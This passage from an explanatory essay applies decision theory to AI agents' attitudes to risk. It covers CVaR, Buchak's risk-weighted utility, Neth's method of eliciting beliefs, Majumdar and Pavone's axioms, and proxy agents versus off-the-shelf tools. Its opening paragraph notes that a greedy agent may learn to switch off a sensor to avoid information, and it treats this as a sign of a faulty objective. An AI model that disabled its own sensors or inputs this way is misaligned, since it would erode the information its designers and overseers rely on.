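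Because a greedy agent is a sophisticated chooser, it may also give up reward to avoid information. If it has an action that turns off a sensor before a decision, it could learn to take that action even at a loss of reward. A designer who sees such behaviour should suspect the objective before the learning algorithm.

A nested agent gambles in both versions of the Allais game and never later prefers to reverse its choice. It values the second version at $1,003,669, but would value the same lottery at only $974,299 if a single draw decided the outcome. It avoids inconsistency by treating the multi-stage and single-draw lotteries as different prospects.

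### Hammond's proof and the dynamic-programming theorem

Marthe and colleagues derive independence in their theorem much as Hammond does in his argument, by placing a choice after a random event.

Hammond's argument allows every expected utility. It treats an outcome as a complete description of how things end, including anything the agent received along the way. Marthe and colleagues also require the agent to choose well without knowing its past reward, so their theorem allows only the mean and exponential utilities.

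Hammond's argument, if correct, shows that an agent that maximises the CVaR of its return has something wrong with its preferences, but it does not show that CVaR is hard to optimise. The theorem implies only that dynamic programming may miss that agent's best policy unless the agent has extra memory, such as a record of its remaining threshold. This is not evidence that CVaR is an irrational objective.

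### Describing, prescribing and designing

A theory that describes people's choices well may be a poor basis for designing a machine. Prospect theory fits people's attraction to lottery tickets, but an agent that uses its probability weights will overvalue unlikely large gains. Buchak's theory is normative, but it allows many risk functions, so it doesn't determine which one a designer should use.

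Buchak also discusses an interpretive use of decision theory, in which an observer infers from an agent's choices what it believes and wants. Distortion makes this harder. In Neth's example, Bob values money linearly and pays at most 10 cents for a bet that wins $1 if a fair coin lands heads. An observer who assumed expected utility would conclude that Bob gives heads a probability of 0.1, when he gives it 0.5 and r(0.5) = 0.1.

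Neth separates an agent's beliefs from its risk attitude by first finding an event for which the agent is indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning it if the event does not. The agent must consider these two outcomes equally likely, whatever its risk function r. The price it will pay for such a bet then gives r(0.5). The same procedure could help determine whether a trained agent's caution comes from its distortion function or from a wrong model of its environment.

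Dabney and colleagues cite Anirudha Majumdar and Marco Pavone, who argued in 2017 that robots should use distortion risk measures. Majumdar and Pavone proposed six axioms for robots' risk measures. Four are the conditions for coherence. The other two require that the risk of a cost depend only on its probability distribution and that, if two costs always rise and fall together, the risk of their sum equal the sum of their risks. The measures that meet all six are essentially the distorted expectations with concave g.

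These axioms require linear utility and forbid boldness, whereas Buchak leaves both to the agent. But they require only weak dominance, so CVaR satisfies all six and fails Buchak's test. They also apply to a single evaluation, so static, greedy and nested agents can all use a measure that satisfies them. The case for each axiom depends on what the system is for. For example, requiring the risk of a sum to be no more than the sum of the risks makes sense for a robot that should benefit from spreading its risks, but not for a program that searches for one exceptional solution.

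### Whose attitude to risk

When an agent acts for somebody, the designer also has to decide whose attitude to risk it should have. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) give the example of Nate and Kate, who both like a popular restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. The popular restaurant has a 50% chance of a free table, while the mediocre one takes reservations. Nate takes the chance and Kate makes the reservation. If the dinners are worth 2.2 and 1, and finding no table is worth 0, the gamble has a mean of 1.1 but is worth only 0.55 under r(p) = p². Two assistants with identical estimates should therefore choose different restaurants for Nate and Kate.

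They compare two models, proxy agents and off-the-shelf tools. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude to risk, much as a personal assistant follows a client's wishes. An off-the-shelf tool has an attitude to risk that its developer sets or tightly limits. Its closest human counterpart is a professional such as a lawyer, who works under rules the client cannot change. The right model depends on the stakes and on who else could get hurt. For example, a user's tolerance for risk is a good reason for an agent to take a chance on dinner, but a weak reason for it to drive fast past pedestrians.

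A proxy also needs reliable information about its user. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude from research on people that hypothetical choices predict real ones poorly, and that people's general statements about their attitude to risk are more reliable than their preferences between lotteries. This is a problem for methods like that of Liu and colleagues, which rely on choices between gambles. Sorting people into a few broad risk classes may work better than fitting a function to each person.

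Clatterbuck and colleagues note that unusual weights on small or large probabilities can reflect a person's attitude to risk or mistakes in reasoning about probability. A proxy should copy the attitude but not the mistakes, and even an accurately fitted curve does not separate them. Asking the user again with the odds shown as frequencies, such as 1 case in 100, could help, because this is more likely to correct a mistake than to change an attitude.
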